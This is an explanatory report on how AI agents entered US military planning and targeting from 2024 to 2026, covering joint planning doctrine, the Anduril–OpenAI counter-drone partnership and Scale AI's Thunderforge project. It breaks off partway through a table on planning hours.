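# AI agents in US military planning and command, 2024–2026

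## What AI agents are and how US military staffs plan and decide

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, searching data and acting on the results. It usually runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, the US Department of Defense moved from chat assistants, which answer one message at a time, toward agents that carry out stretches of staff work by themselves. Staff work is the reading, calculating and drafting that headquarters officers do so that a commander can decide what a force will do. Whether agents change who makes these decisions depends partly on what the software does between a request and an answer, and partly on where in military planning a particular person must decide.

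### One request, two kinds of software

Suppose a planner needs to know whether a certain port can support a brigade, an Army formation of about 4,000 soldiers and their vehicles, and whether the whole brigade can move through it in twelve days.

With a chat assistant, the planner types the question and gets one reply, which the model produces from patterns in its training text and whatever she pasted in. The reply may be a sensible list of things to look into (depth of water at the pier, cranes, parking space, the roads out). It may also include a pier depth that the model made up, with nothing to distinguish it from the other numbers. If she wants the current figure, she looks it up herself, pastes it in and asks again.

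An agent can use the same language model, but inside a loop. An ordinary program gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as a port database, a shipping schedule and a simulation of cargo moving through a harbor. The model first writes a plan, then a request in a fixed format, such as a query for the port's record. The program runs the query, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final draft or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

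An invented example shows why the loop can matter. The database returns one usable pier, a yard that holds 600 vehicles and a road that can clear 150 vehicles a day. The brigade has 2,000 vehicles on four ships, and each ship takes two days to unload. Based on the pier alone, the job takes eight days, which is within the twelve-day limit. In the simulation, however, vehicles come ashore at 250 a day and leave at 150, so the yard is full after day six. From then on the ships can unload only as fast as the road clears, and the last vehicle leaves on day fourteen. The agent might then check the port record against a second database, find a smaller figure for the yard and run the simulation again. The result would still be fourteen days, because the road limits how fast vehicles can leave. The agent then drafts half a page saying that the brigade can't meet the twelve-day limit without a second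 road or a railway, with a source beside each number.

The planner has saved an afternoon, but she hasn't seen the steps, which she performed herself in the chat. A wrong number at the second step affects everything after it. If each of ten steps were right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Real errors aren't independent, and a good checking step catches some of them, so this isn't a forecast for any actual product. But it shows why it matters whether the planner receives only the draft or also the log of queries and results.

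Vendors use the word "agent" loosely, and some products they sell as agents are chat assistants with document search. A fair test is whether the software picks and runs its next step without a new instruction from a person.

### The seven steps of joint planning

US headquarters that command forces from more than one service would normally take up the port question during the joint planning process. Military doctrine sets out the seven steps of this process in Joint Publication 5-0.

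1. Initiation. The President, the Secretary of Defense or a senior commander calls for a plan. The commander who will have to carry it out gives the staff initial guidance on the problem and the time available.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the mission requires, with what forces, limits and assumptions. "The brigade can be ashore and moving in twelve days" is a typical assumption, and somebody has to test it. The commander then approves a short mission statement (who, what, when, where and why) and tells the staff what result he or she intends.
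3. Course-of-action development. The staff drafts several courses of action, each one an option for how the force could carry out the mission. An option has to be adequate to the mission, feasible with the forces at hand, acceptable in cost and risk, clearly different from the other options, and complete.
4. Analysis and wargaming. Officers play each option through against an opponent who fights back, turn by turn, in a pattern of action, reaction and counteraction. They are looking for the place where the option breaks.
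5. Comparison. The staff scores the options against a set of criteria and recommends one.
6. Approval. The commander picks an option, changes it, combines two, or sends the staff back to work. For major operations the choice also goes up to the Secretary of Defense.
7. Plan or order development. The staff turns the chosen option into a full document, with annexes on intelligence, supply and the movement of forces, and the commander approves it. Actually starting a major operation takes a separate order from the Secretary on the President's authority.

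The commander must therefore make decisions in steps one, two, six and seven, and formally chooses between the options in step six. The staff does most of the work in steps three to five, and a planning agent has the most to offer there because these steps involve a great deal of drafting and calculation under time pressure.

Much of the decision is also made in these steps. By step six the commander sees perhaps three options, and those the staff dropped in step three are no longer among them. An agent that drafts the options therefore influences the choice even if the commander's own steps don't change. Human staffs have always filtered options too, and not always well. Officers complain about briefings that contain one real option and two that nobody meant seriously. Software that produces ten drafts in an hour might give the commander a wider choice, but ten drafts from one model can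 share one wrong assumption, about a road for example, in which case the choice isn't really wider. A commander needs to be able to see the assumptions and the discarded options along with the finalists.

### From finding a target to striking it

Targeting has its own routine, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe in their targeting manual as a cycle of phases. Their student guide names all six: end state and commander's objectives; target development and prioritization; capabilities analysis; commander's decision and force assignment; mission planning and force execution; and assessment. Before the commander's decision in phase four, the staff builds a list of targets and works out which weapons would have the wanted effect on each. After it, units plan and fly the missions.

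That cycle works for a bridge, which will still be there tomorrow. For a missile launcher that appears on a road while aircraft are already in the air, forces run a much shorter sequence within the fifth phase:

- Find: a sensor picks up something that could be a target.
- Fix: the staff establishes where it is and what it is.
- Track: sensors stay on it.
- Target: officers choose a weapon, check the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians, and get approval from whoever holds the authority to strike.
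- Engage: the order goes to a crew, and the crew carries it out.
- Assess: the staff works out what the strike did.

Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain. The human decision comes in the "target" step, and the commander has often delegated it in advance to an officer on the operations floor, who may have only minutes to make it.

NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine adds "exploit" to the sequence before "assess". In a formal reservation to that doctrine, Italy stated that in this kind of fast targeting, a force obtains positive identification of the target in the fix step. On that view, identification comes two steps before approval. If software does the fixing, the officer who approves the strike relies on an identification that another person or the software has already made, and has little time to redo it. The officer still makes the decision when the early steps are faster, but it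 can rest on less of the officer's own checking than the word "approval" implies.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials often use two phrases to describe what people still control. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it. On an armed drone, for example, software may keep the camera on a moving truck, but a crew member must release the missile. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, the rapid-firing gun that defends US warships against incoming missiles, can run this way. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires without waiting for approval, because there is no time to ask when a missile is seconds away, but a sailor can shut it off.

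Both phrases describe a single step, though press releases sometimes apply one of them to a whole product. An agent might search six databases and rule out four ports with nobody watching, then draft an order and wait for a person to sign it (in the loop). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require either arrangement in every case. A claim about human control is therefore more useful when it specifies which step waits for a person and what that person can see at that point.

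### New names for the same things

Anyone who reads the sources on this subject in order of date will see several names change while the things behind them stay put.

The Department of War and the Department of Defense are the same department. President Trump introduced the new name in a 2025 executive order, but a formal change also needs an act of Congress, as Brandi Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Official releases since the order mostly use the new name or its abbreviation, DoW, while much of the press still uses the old one.

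Pacific Command, formerly Indo-Pacific Command, is a combatant command, a US headquarters that directs forces of all services in a region or for a function. President Truman established it in 1947, and according to Army Times (2026) it was officially Pacific Command until May 2018. U.S. Pacific Command (2026) announced the return to the older name on June 16, 2026. Its area is unchanged and runs from the waters off the US West Coast to India's western border (Breaking Defense, *Goodbye INDOPACOM*, 2026). A 2025 contract for an "INDOPACOM" planning tool and a late 2026 release about a "PACOM" one therefore refer to the same headquarters.

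On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump's reason, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, was that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful." Section 3 of the order, whose full text appeared in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever existing law already covers as artificial intelligence. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a separate legal definition. Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants, so both terms will remain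 in use for years.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that go beyond human-level general intelligence, and Vincent noted that the new official usage does not mark such a technical advance. The Marine Corps told its personnel on October 23 to adopt the term, but its guidance left the requirements on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In a Pentagon release from November 2026, "SI" agents are AI agents.

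The order also affected the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's shared AI programs and became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026. Cameron Stanley has led the office since January 2026 and reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The department expects programs, open solicitations and industry partnerships to continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

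### How far along a system is, and who says so

A headline that the military "is using" an AI agent can refer to very different situations. It helps to keep four of them apart.

An *announced* system is one that a company or an official has said will exist, often based on a contract. This category includes systems under a prototype contract, which is an agreement to build and test something. Such a contract can lead to a larger purchase, but it doesn't show that any staff is using the system. A *demonstrated* system has run in front of an audience, usually on data and a scenario that its makers prepared. When a system has been *tried in an exercise*, military users have worked with it in training, where they face time pressure and make mistakes but have no real enemy. A system *used in operations* has supported real missions. Some projects never get past one of these stages, and some skip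 one.

The source of a claim matters as much as the stage. A company knows its product best, but it also wants to sell it. Companies rarely publish failed runs, and a claim that planning time fell from days to minutes usually comes without the details an outsider would need to check it, such as the task, the staff involved and the quality of the plan.

Pentagon releases tend to be reliable on facts that an auditor or a congressional committee could check, such as dates, contract values and unit names. Their claims about performance deserve more caution, because the office that issues the release often runs the program. For example, Stanley said about the renaming of the office he heads, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." The statement doesn't mention any specific system, user or test. It is evidence of what he wants people to believe about his programs, and perhaps of what he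 believes himself.

An independent test is stronger evidence than either. People with no stake in the outcome choose the tasks, compare the agent with a human staff or an older method, and count the errors. Even so, an agent that planned one landing well may do badly on a different coast with worse data.

Outsiders also have less official material than before. According to Vincent, the renamed office's leadership page listed two positions as of late November 2026, Stanley's and his deputy's, while earlier versions had listed more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to her who was running the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-supported battle-management platform.

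### The starting point in December 2024

Before agents, the Pentagon had to decide what to do about chat assistants. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima inside the department's AI office, the CDAO. The task force was to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI, particularly large language models, across the department, according to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). When the CDAO announced the task force, its leader, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, named operational planning among the fields in which the services and combatant commands already wanted to use language models.

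The task force spent twelve months reviewing hundreds of workflows. Radha Plumb, then head of the AI office, told reporters that it had sorted them into 15 areas under two headings, warfighting and enterprise management, according to DefenseScoop. In December 2024 the Pentagon disbanded the task force and set up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out its recommendations. Some members of the task force were to move to the cell, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The AI office runs the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's organization for bringing in commercial technology.

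The 15 areas appear in full on the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page. Eight fall under warfighting:

- command and control, including help with commanders' decisions
- the planning of operations
- logistics
- developing and testing weapons
- uncrewed vehicles and other systems that act autonomously
- intelligence work
- information operations
- operations in cyberspace

The other seven are office functions: financial systems, human resources, enterprise logistics and supply chain, health care information, legal analysis, procurement, and software development with cybersecurity.

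Command and planning are the first two entries on the warfighting list. Logistics and intelligence are closely related to them, since the port question draws on both. Uncrewed systems also involve command when software assigns tasks to drones. The areas are so broad that a tool that summarizes orders and one that drafts whole courses of action would both count as "operational planning". The list shows where officials thought language models might help, but it includes no evidence that any model had yet done the work well.

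The Pentagon funded and scheduled the cell's work as an experiment. It set aside $100 million over fiscal 2024 and 2025 for some of the cell's first projects, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, and gave no dates for putting any tool into service until it had proved useful. The department had used a similar approach for the first version of its system for linking the services' and allies' command networks, which went from experiment to deployment in around 12 months. The first four pilots were to cover two warfighting and two enterprise areas, with combatant commands joining in step-by-step experiments, according to the official announcement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. These details come from the Pentagon or from reporters at its briefings, and the cell's projects were still at the announced stage.

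The word "agent" does not appear in the list of 15 areas. In December 2024, officials spoke of generative AI and large language models. The cell's page still had the same list in July 2026, when agents were already the main subject.

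## The Anduril–OpenAI counter-drone partnership

In the month when the Pentagon set up its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, Anduril and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said they would try using language models to help defend troops and bases against drones, a job that leaves much less time than planning a port. Anduril, co-founded by Oculus Rift inventor Palmer Luckey, makes sensors, interceptors and the software that links them. In its report on the deal, NextGen Defense noted that a drone attack on a US base in Jordan had killed three American soldiers in January 2024.

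### What the companies announced

Anduril announced the partnership on December 4, 2024, and ASDNews reproduces the announcement as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*. OpenAI's models would work with Anduril's equipment and with Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and directing drones and other equipment. The models would train on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations. The companies said they aimed to synthesize time-sensitive data quickly, reduce the burden on operators, and improve operators' awareness of what is going on around them.

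The companies said only that they "will explore" how models could serve these aims, and they gave no customer, date or test. The choice of models was also less settled than press coverage suggested. Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI* reported that the companies would combine GPT-4o and o1 with Anduril's systems, but the announcement names those two only as examples of what OpenAI makes.

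Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) speculated that the deal might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract under which Anduril would pull together large volumes of battlefield data. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" and give them the information to make better decisions.

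### A counter-drone engagement, step by step

Shooting down a drone follows a small, fast version of the kill chain, in which "assess" means judging how dangerous the drone is before anyone shoots.

According to CTech, Anduril's systems detect, assess and monitor drones. They did this before the partnership with OpenAI, using radar processing, image recognition and ordinary calculation. Neither company published how tasks are divided between OpenAI's models and the rest of Lattice, so the remarks below about language models are inferences from what such models do well.

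1. Detect. A radar picks up an echo, or a radio receiver picks up the link between a drone and its pilot. Signal-processing software does this many times a second. A language model has nothing to add.
2. Track. Software joins successive echoes into one path and predicts where the object will be next. It also matches the radar's path with what other sensors report, so that one drone appears on the screen once and not three times. This is the core of what Lattice does, and ordinary arithmetic handles it faster than a language model could.
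3. Identify. The object could be a bird, a hobbyist's drone, a friendly drone coming home or an attacker. Lattice can point a camera at it, and an image-recognition model proposes a label. A language model could help with evidence that exists only in words, such as the day's flight schedule or a message from a neighboring unit that it is about to launch.
4. Assess. The operators need to know which objects are dangerous and which will arrive first. Software can rank them by speed, heading and distance. A language model might add that last night's attackers sent cheap decoys ahead of the real thing, and put the whole assessment into one sentence. This step fits the three announced aims best.
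5. Assign a weapon. Anduril's own range, as TurDef's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* lists it, includes the Pulsar jammers, the small Anvil drone that destroys itself in the attack, and the larger Roadrunner-M. Whether an interceptor can reach the drone in time is a calculation. Whether a written order forbids jamming near a hospital's helicopter pad is a reading task, and a language model could flag it.
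6. Engage. Somebody with the authority approves, and the weapon goes. Flight software steers an interceptor. A language model could draft the report afterward.

The companies also said that the partnership would improve counter-drone systems' ability to "respond" to threats, which could cover the last two steps, but they did not explain what a model would do in those steps. The contents of the training data are also unclear. If Anduril's library consists mainly of sensor recordings, OpenAI's models may have been meant to identify drones directly, in competition with smaller and faster software. If it consists mainly of operators' reports, the models were more likely meant for assessment.

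It is also unclear whether the companies had an agent in mind, since the announcement does not use the word. A model that writes a line of text beside each track is an assistant, whereas one that looks up the flight schedule, orders the camera to turn, checks the result and recommends a weapon would be an agent.

Either kind of system could make an error that a counter-drone crew has little chance of catching. For example, the model might misread a time in the schedule and write "matches friendly flight, returning." The planner given the invented pier depth could look the number up, but an officer with a drone a minute away probably wouldn't have time to check.

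### What a hundred seconds allows

A drone flying straight at a base at 40 meters a second would arrive 100 seconds after radar detected it 4 kilometers out. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Lattice or of an OpenAI model.

The defenders can't use the full 100 seconds. Suppose they want to hit the drone at least 800 meters away, to keep the explosive and wreckage away from people, and their interceptor flies at 80 meters a second. They must launch by the time the drone is 1,200 meters away. The two then meet ten seconds later, 800 meters from the base. The drone is 1,200 meters away 70 seconds after detection, so everything before the launch has to fit into 70 seconds.

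| | No language model | Quick model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors build a track and a camera picture | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Model writes its assessment | none | 3 s | 25 s |
| Officer reads the evidence | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Officer decides | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Launch, counted from detection | 55 s | 48 s | 70 s |
| Drone's distance at launch | 1,800 m | 2,080 m | 1,200 m |
| Time to spare | 15 s | 22 s | 0 s |

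The model helps only if it saves the officer more reading time than it takes to write. The quick model takes three seconds and saves ten. The slow one also saves ten but takes 25, which uses up the whole margin, so a second look at the camera would make the launch too late. This matters for the models the companies mentioned because o1 works through a problem at length before it answers. An agent that makes five calls at five seconds each also takes 25 seconds.

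Distance from the data center could add to the delay. In 2024 OpenAI ran GPT-4o and o1 in data centers, so a remote base would have needed a connection, which an enemy could jam. In February 2026, while OpenAI was negotiating its own agreement with the Pentagon, Altman told employees that the company would keep its models in the cloud and off "edge systems", a category that can include aircraft and drones, according to Fortune (2026).

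When several drones arrive at once, the officer becomes the bottleneck. If three arrive together and one officer spends 25 seconds on each (ten reading, fifteen deciding), the third approval comes 98 seconds after detection even with the quick model, two seconds before impact. An instant model would shorten that to 95 seconds. The defenders could assign more officers, let one approval cover the whole group, or move the officer from in the loop to on the loop. If one approval covers a group, however, the software makes part of the decision by choosing which tracks to include.

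Language models look more useful outside those 100 seconds. Before an attack, there is time for a model to turn pages of rules and friendly flight plans into settings that an officer can check. Afterward, a model could help write up the attack and compare it with those of earlier nights. Voice control of drone swarms, a later use of language models, also suits their skill with words, since the model turns a spoken order into instructions that other software carries out.

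### OpenAI's rules and the objections to the deal

OpenAI's terms of use barred "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that line. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it still barred using its tools to harm people, develop weapons or destroy property, but that some national security uses fit its mission.

OpenAI (2024) repeated those prohibitions on October 24, six weeks before the Anduril deal, and said its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the company's rules and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. It listed scientific research, logistics, translation and summarizing, and the study and reduction of civilian harm as examples of work it might take on, but did not list air defense.

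The deal conflicts with a literal reading of the rule, since a counter-drone interceptor exists to destroy property. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Washington Post that the deal complied because it concerned systems that defend against pilotless aircraft, and the company said the partnership covered no other uses, as Engadget reported. OpenAI was interpreting the rule by its purpose. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because attack drones carry no crew and stopping one can save the people below.

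It is unclear what would keep the technology limited to countering drones. Software that tracks a drone and judges its intentions can do much the same with a piloted aircraft. The companies' announcement lists "legacy manned platforms" alongside drones as threats to US and allied forces, although it limits the partnership's focus to counter-drone systems.

On the day of the announcement, some OpenAI employees wrote on an internal forum that they doubted the company could confine its models to defense against drones. They asked how it would prevent the models from being used against manned aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Some staff members supported the deal. The Washington Post saw messages from the forum, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends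 military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes the Post's report.

OpenAI's leaders answered that the work with Anduril was purely defensive. They also argued that democratically elected governments should have the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. The argument about democracies supports working with the Pentagon in general but barely addresses the employees' narrower question about manned aircraft, and The Decoder's account includes no technical or contractual limit that would settle it. The Decoder called the line between offense and defense blurry and noted that Anduril also develops autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks.

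OpenAI's deal with Anduril differed from its rival Anthropic's deal with Palantir mainly in how close the models would come to a weapon. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* reported that Anthropic had partnered with Palantir a month before the Anduril deal to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies. That partnership offered access to a general-purpose model, while the Anduril plan concerned one specific job that ends in shooting down drones.

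In 2024, the companies said little about human responsibility for firing. They promised "robust oversight" and protocols that would emphasize trust and accountability, and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, spoke of helping operators make faster and more accurate decisions. The companies did not specify which step would require a human decision or what that person would see. OpenAI was more specific in 2026, when it listed a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons among the restrictions in its Pentagon agreement.

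### What became of the partnership

By late 2026, neither company had publicly reported a product, test or contract from the partnership, and neither had announced its end.

In October 2025 the Army office responsible for missiles and the Defense Innovation Unit picked Anduril's Lattice as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control software, which works out how and when to shoot at a target. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) quotes the Army's product manager as saying that the competition took place in a "realistic operational environment". It gives no scores and does not mention OpenAI or language models, so it is evidence only about Anduril.

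In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work across the Pentagon and other federal agencies, chose Anduril's Lattice as its common command software. PJ Media's *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026), a commentary that reproduces part of the official release, put the order at $87 million, the first under an Army agreement with Anduril that could grow to $20 billion. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said testing had shown the need for a common system, but his statement doesn't show how well Lattice performs. The reproduced part of the release names no outside supplier of AI models.

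PJ Media's writer also asked, without finding an answer, whether Lattice had been running at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana when drones entered its restricted airspace shortly before. The evidence that Lattice has been used in training is better. Vincent (2026) reports in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that Lattice was the new element in Northern Command's September 2026 exercise. Lattice is also part of Thunderforge, the Defense Innovation Unit's planning project.

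The silence about OpenAI's models may mean that the work is secret, that the models do something too minor inside Lattice to announce, or that the companies have let the project lapse. Anduril would benefit commercially from advertising a famous partner's technology in a product that keeps winning contracts, and it hasn't done so. A lapsed or very small project therefore seems more likely than a successful one, though silence is weak evidence when the work is military.

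## Thunderforge, the Defense Innovation Unit's planning project

Thunderforge is the Defense Innovation Unit's attempt to bring AI agents into the planning of large campaigns. Headquarters do this planning over weeks or years, so delay matters less than it does for a counter-drone officer, who has seconds to read a model's output. The harder problem is whether anyone can check the result. Thunderforge is aimed mainly at the middle steps of joint planning, from drafting courses of action to comparing them.

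### The award of March 2025

On March 5, 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) announced a prototype contract with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers and builds software on top of their models. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) calls the project the Defense Department's flagship program for AI in planning and its first attempt to build agents into military workflows. The announcements did not disclose the contract's value, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*.

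The DIU had asked for bids in 2024, on the grounds that planners must absorb information from many sources and write detailed plans under time pressure. The military wanted software that could do four jobs, which DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists:

- take in and summarize large volumes of planning information
- pick out important patterns and relationships in it
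- write drafts of operations plans, of concept plans (which are less detailed) and of operations orders
- wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks

Scale AI leads the work and builds the agents, and Microsoft supplies language models. Accounts of Anduril's part differ slightly. Breaking Defense describes Anduril's Lattice as the project's data-sharing system, whereas Scale AI wrote that Anduril would connect Scale's language models to Lattice's modeling and simulation tools. Most later descriptions of Thunderforge concern agents that run simulated battles rather than agents that read live sensor data. The companies also mentioned other "global" subcontractors without naming them.

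The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command (since renamed Pacific Command), which faces China, and European Command, which faces Russia. The DIU expected them to use the system for campaign development (arranging a series of operations toward one aim), theater-wide resource allocation (dividing scarce ships, aircraft, munitions and fuel among the operations that need them) and strategic assessment (judging whether the campaign is achieving its aim).

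Software is better suited to resource allocation than to strategic assessment. Resource allocation is partly arithmetic, which a planner can check, while strategic assessment depends on what leaders in Beijing or Moscow intend, which no database contains.

At the time of the award, when Thunderforge was still a plan, General Peter Andrysiak, European Command's chief of staff, praised it as a crucial tool for digitizing the command's decision-making, MeriTalk reported. The DIU intended to extend the system to the other combatant commands if it met expectations.

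Scale AI promised that its agents would always work "under human oversight" but did not say which steps would require a person's approval.

### From a draft plan to a list of weaknesses

The fullest public account of the design is an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reprints in part. Several agents critique the same war plan in parallel, each from the perspective of a different military domain, such as sea or air, and flag weaknesses the human planners may have missed. The system would eventually query internal databases and run the department's own simulations.

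Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes three layers. Planners type questions in ordinary language into an interface. Agents in the middle layer call other software and combine the answers. The bottom layer consists of simulation models that the department has already validated.

SAFE-SiM, from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is one of the first simulators chosen for the project. It models missions from the seafloor to space, including cyber operations and electronic warfare, and runs faster than real time. A staff can therefore run a theater-wide scenario many times, while an ordinary wargame might allow only a handful of runs.

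Access to such simulators is a bottleneck. The department has hundreds of specialized models, but according to Scale AI they can take days to run, produce results that are hard to interpret and need expert operators, known as operations research and systems analysts. In a crisis, staffs often drop the modeling first because they can't wait for it. If an agent could set up a run from a plain-language request, planners might get simulations in cases where they now get none.

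An invented plan shows how the parts would fit together. None of the figures describes a real force.

1. The planner enters a course of action. Twenty-four fighters will fly from an island airfield, two sorties each per day, and each sortie burns eight tons of fuel, which makes 384 tons a day. The airfield's tanks hold 3,000 tons, and a tanker ship refills them every seven days. In seven days the fighters burn 2,688 tons, so the plan seems to have 312 tons to spare.
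2. The agents work in parallel. An air agent compares the sortie rate with maintenance records and finds no problem. A logistics agent looks up the tanks and the tanker's schedule and finds no problem either. A maritime agent queries a database of enemy missiles and reports that the tanker's route lies within their range. A safer route would add two days.
3. A coordinating agent combines the answers. Over nine days the fighters need 3,456 tons, so the tanks would run dry late on the eighth day.
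4. An agent turns the plan into the input format that the simulator requires, runs it many times with different weather and enemy moves, and reads the results.
5. The agent changes one variable and runs the scenario again. At 36 sorties a day the fighters burn 288 tons, or 2,592 tons in nine days, which leaves enough for the tanker to arrive a day late.
6. The planner receives the weakness and two ways to deal with it. The tanker can take the safer route while the fighters fly 36 sorties, or it can take the direct route while they fly 48.

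Step three is the useful one, because none of the specialist agents found the fuel gap alone. The last step leaves a choice between flying fewer sorties and putting the tanker's crew in more danger. A simulation can estimate both, but under joint doctrine the commander decides how much risk to the crew a sortie is worth.

Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector, told IEEE Spectrum that operators would "apply their strategic judgment to the options generated" instead of managing a single process closely. In the invented case, applying judgment means choosing a route, which the planner can do in a minute, but checking the options takes longer. Suppose the logistics agent took its figure of eight tons from the record of an older aircraft, and the real figure is ten. Even at the reduced rate, the fighters would burn 360 tons a day, or 3,240 tons in nine days, and the tanks would run dry.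 Every simulated run would use the wrong figure, so a thousand runs would show the reduced plan working. More runs would improve the planner's estimate of the weather's effects without exposing the error.

Bryce Goodman, who led the project for the DIU, acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that language models sometimes invent answers. A model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator would probably catch that mistake, because its ships can't cross land, but it would not catch a plausible fuel figure for the wrong aircraft. The most dangerous errors in a system like Thunderforge are therefore likely to be mundane, and planners need to see where each input came from more than they need more simulation runs.

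The DIU asked for agents that could both criticize plans and draft them. A mistaken criticism of a staff's draft wastes some time but leaves the draft intact, whereas an agent that drafts the courses of action also filters the options the commander sees. Scale AI stressed that Thunderforge was less about faster paperwork than about steps such as course-of-action development, which require more expertise and judgment.

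### The Pacific Sentry exercise

Pacific Command tried part of Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff and the command's components plan and fight against a simulated enemy. The 2025 exercise had two halves, and Defense One published *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) between them.

Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One that staff had used online AI tools in the exercise for the first time during its first half, in early April. For the second half, he planned to combine Thunderforge with the "reasoning models" then available. Thunderforge would contribute modeling, simulation and assessment of courses of action. He called language models a stepping stone to "agentic warfare" and hoped they would eventually help the staff follow how a fight was going.

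Stephenson also wanted simulations that ran faster and evaluated more outcomes. For instance, a carrier group preparing for a raid could practice against simulated ships, because the command doesn't have enough real ones to stand in for the Chinese navy.

He was describing intentions. beSpacific's extract from IEEE Spectrum confirms that Pacific Command tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025 and describes the project as still in its early stages. It doesn't identify the capabilities or report how they performed. Several facts would show how much the test proved:

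- which models ran, and whether they could reach the simulators and classified databases
- how many planners used the agents, and for which steps
- how many of the agents' objections were correct
- whether any officer changed a plan because of one

Pacific Sentry counts as a trial in an exercise, but it was a poor setting for a controlled comparison. Completing the scenario helps the command's components earn certification as combat-ready, so the staff had good reason to use whatever method worked. Even a successful exercise would not have shown how much the agents contributed.

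### The claim of 36 percent

In 2026 Scale AI began advertising a 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time." The claim appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored download page on Defense One's website for an electronic book on AI agents. Scale AI also promises real-world results there from Thunderforge at the two commands.

Scale AI's own web page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* makes a narrower claim, "36% faster mission and mission analysis", with no source beside it. The wording looks like an editing slip. In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarized a Breaking Defense item reporting that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output as good as or better than that of control groups. The summary attributed the result to independent testing by "a leading defense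 research organization".

This subject mostly lacks independent tests with control groups, but the summary of this one doesn't name the organization or give the number of teams or the design. It also describes the intended readers of Scale AI's electronic book in nearly the same words as the sponsored page. The Breaking Defense item may therefore have repeated the company's own material, in which case all the accounts of the 36 percent come from one source.

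A time saving measured with only a few teams could be due to chance. Suppose five teams without agents took 20, 24, 30, 34 and 42 hours over mission analysis, and five teams with agents took 10, 14, 18, 24 and 30. The averages are 30 and 19.2 hours, a saving of 36 percent. But times vary so much within each group that the 95 percent confidence interval for the saving runs from about minus 1 hour to plus 23, so the test could not rule out that the agents saved no time. With fifty teams in each group and the same averages and spread, the interval would be roughly 7.5 to 14 hours, which would be strong evidence that the agents saved time.

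Other details could change the meaning of the result:

- The control teams may have had ordinary chat assistants, or they may have had no AI at all.
- The teams may have been experienced joint planners or students.
- The graders who judged quality may have known which teams used agents.
- "36 percent faster" might mean 36 percent less time, as the sponsored page implies. Read as a speed, it means only about 26 percent less time, because 1 divided by 1.36 is 0.735.

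Even if the result is solid, it applies only to mission analysis, one of seven planning steps. The table uses a hypothetical crisis plan that takes a staff ten days of round-the-clock work, and assumes a saving of 36 percent in mission analysis and no change in the other steps.

| Planning step | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
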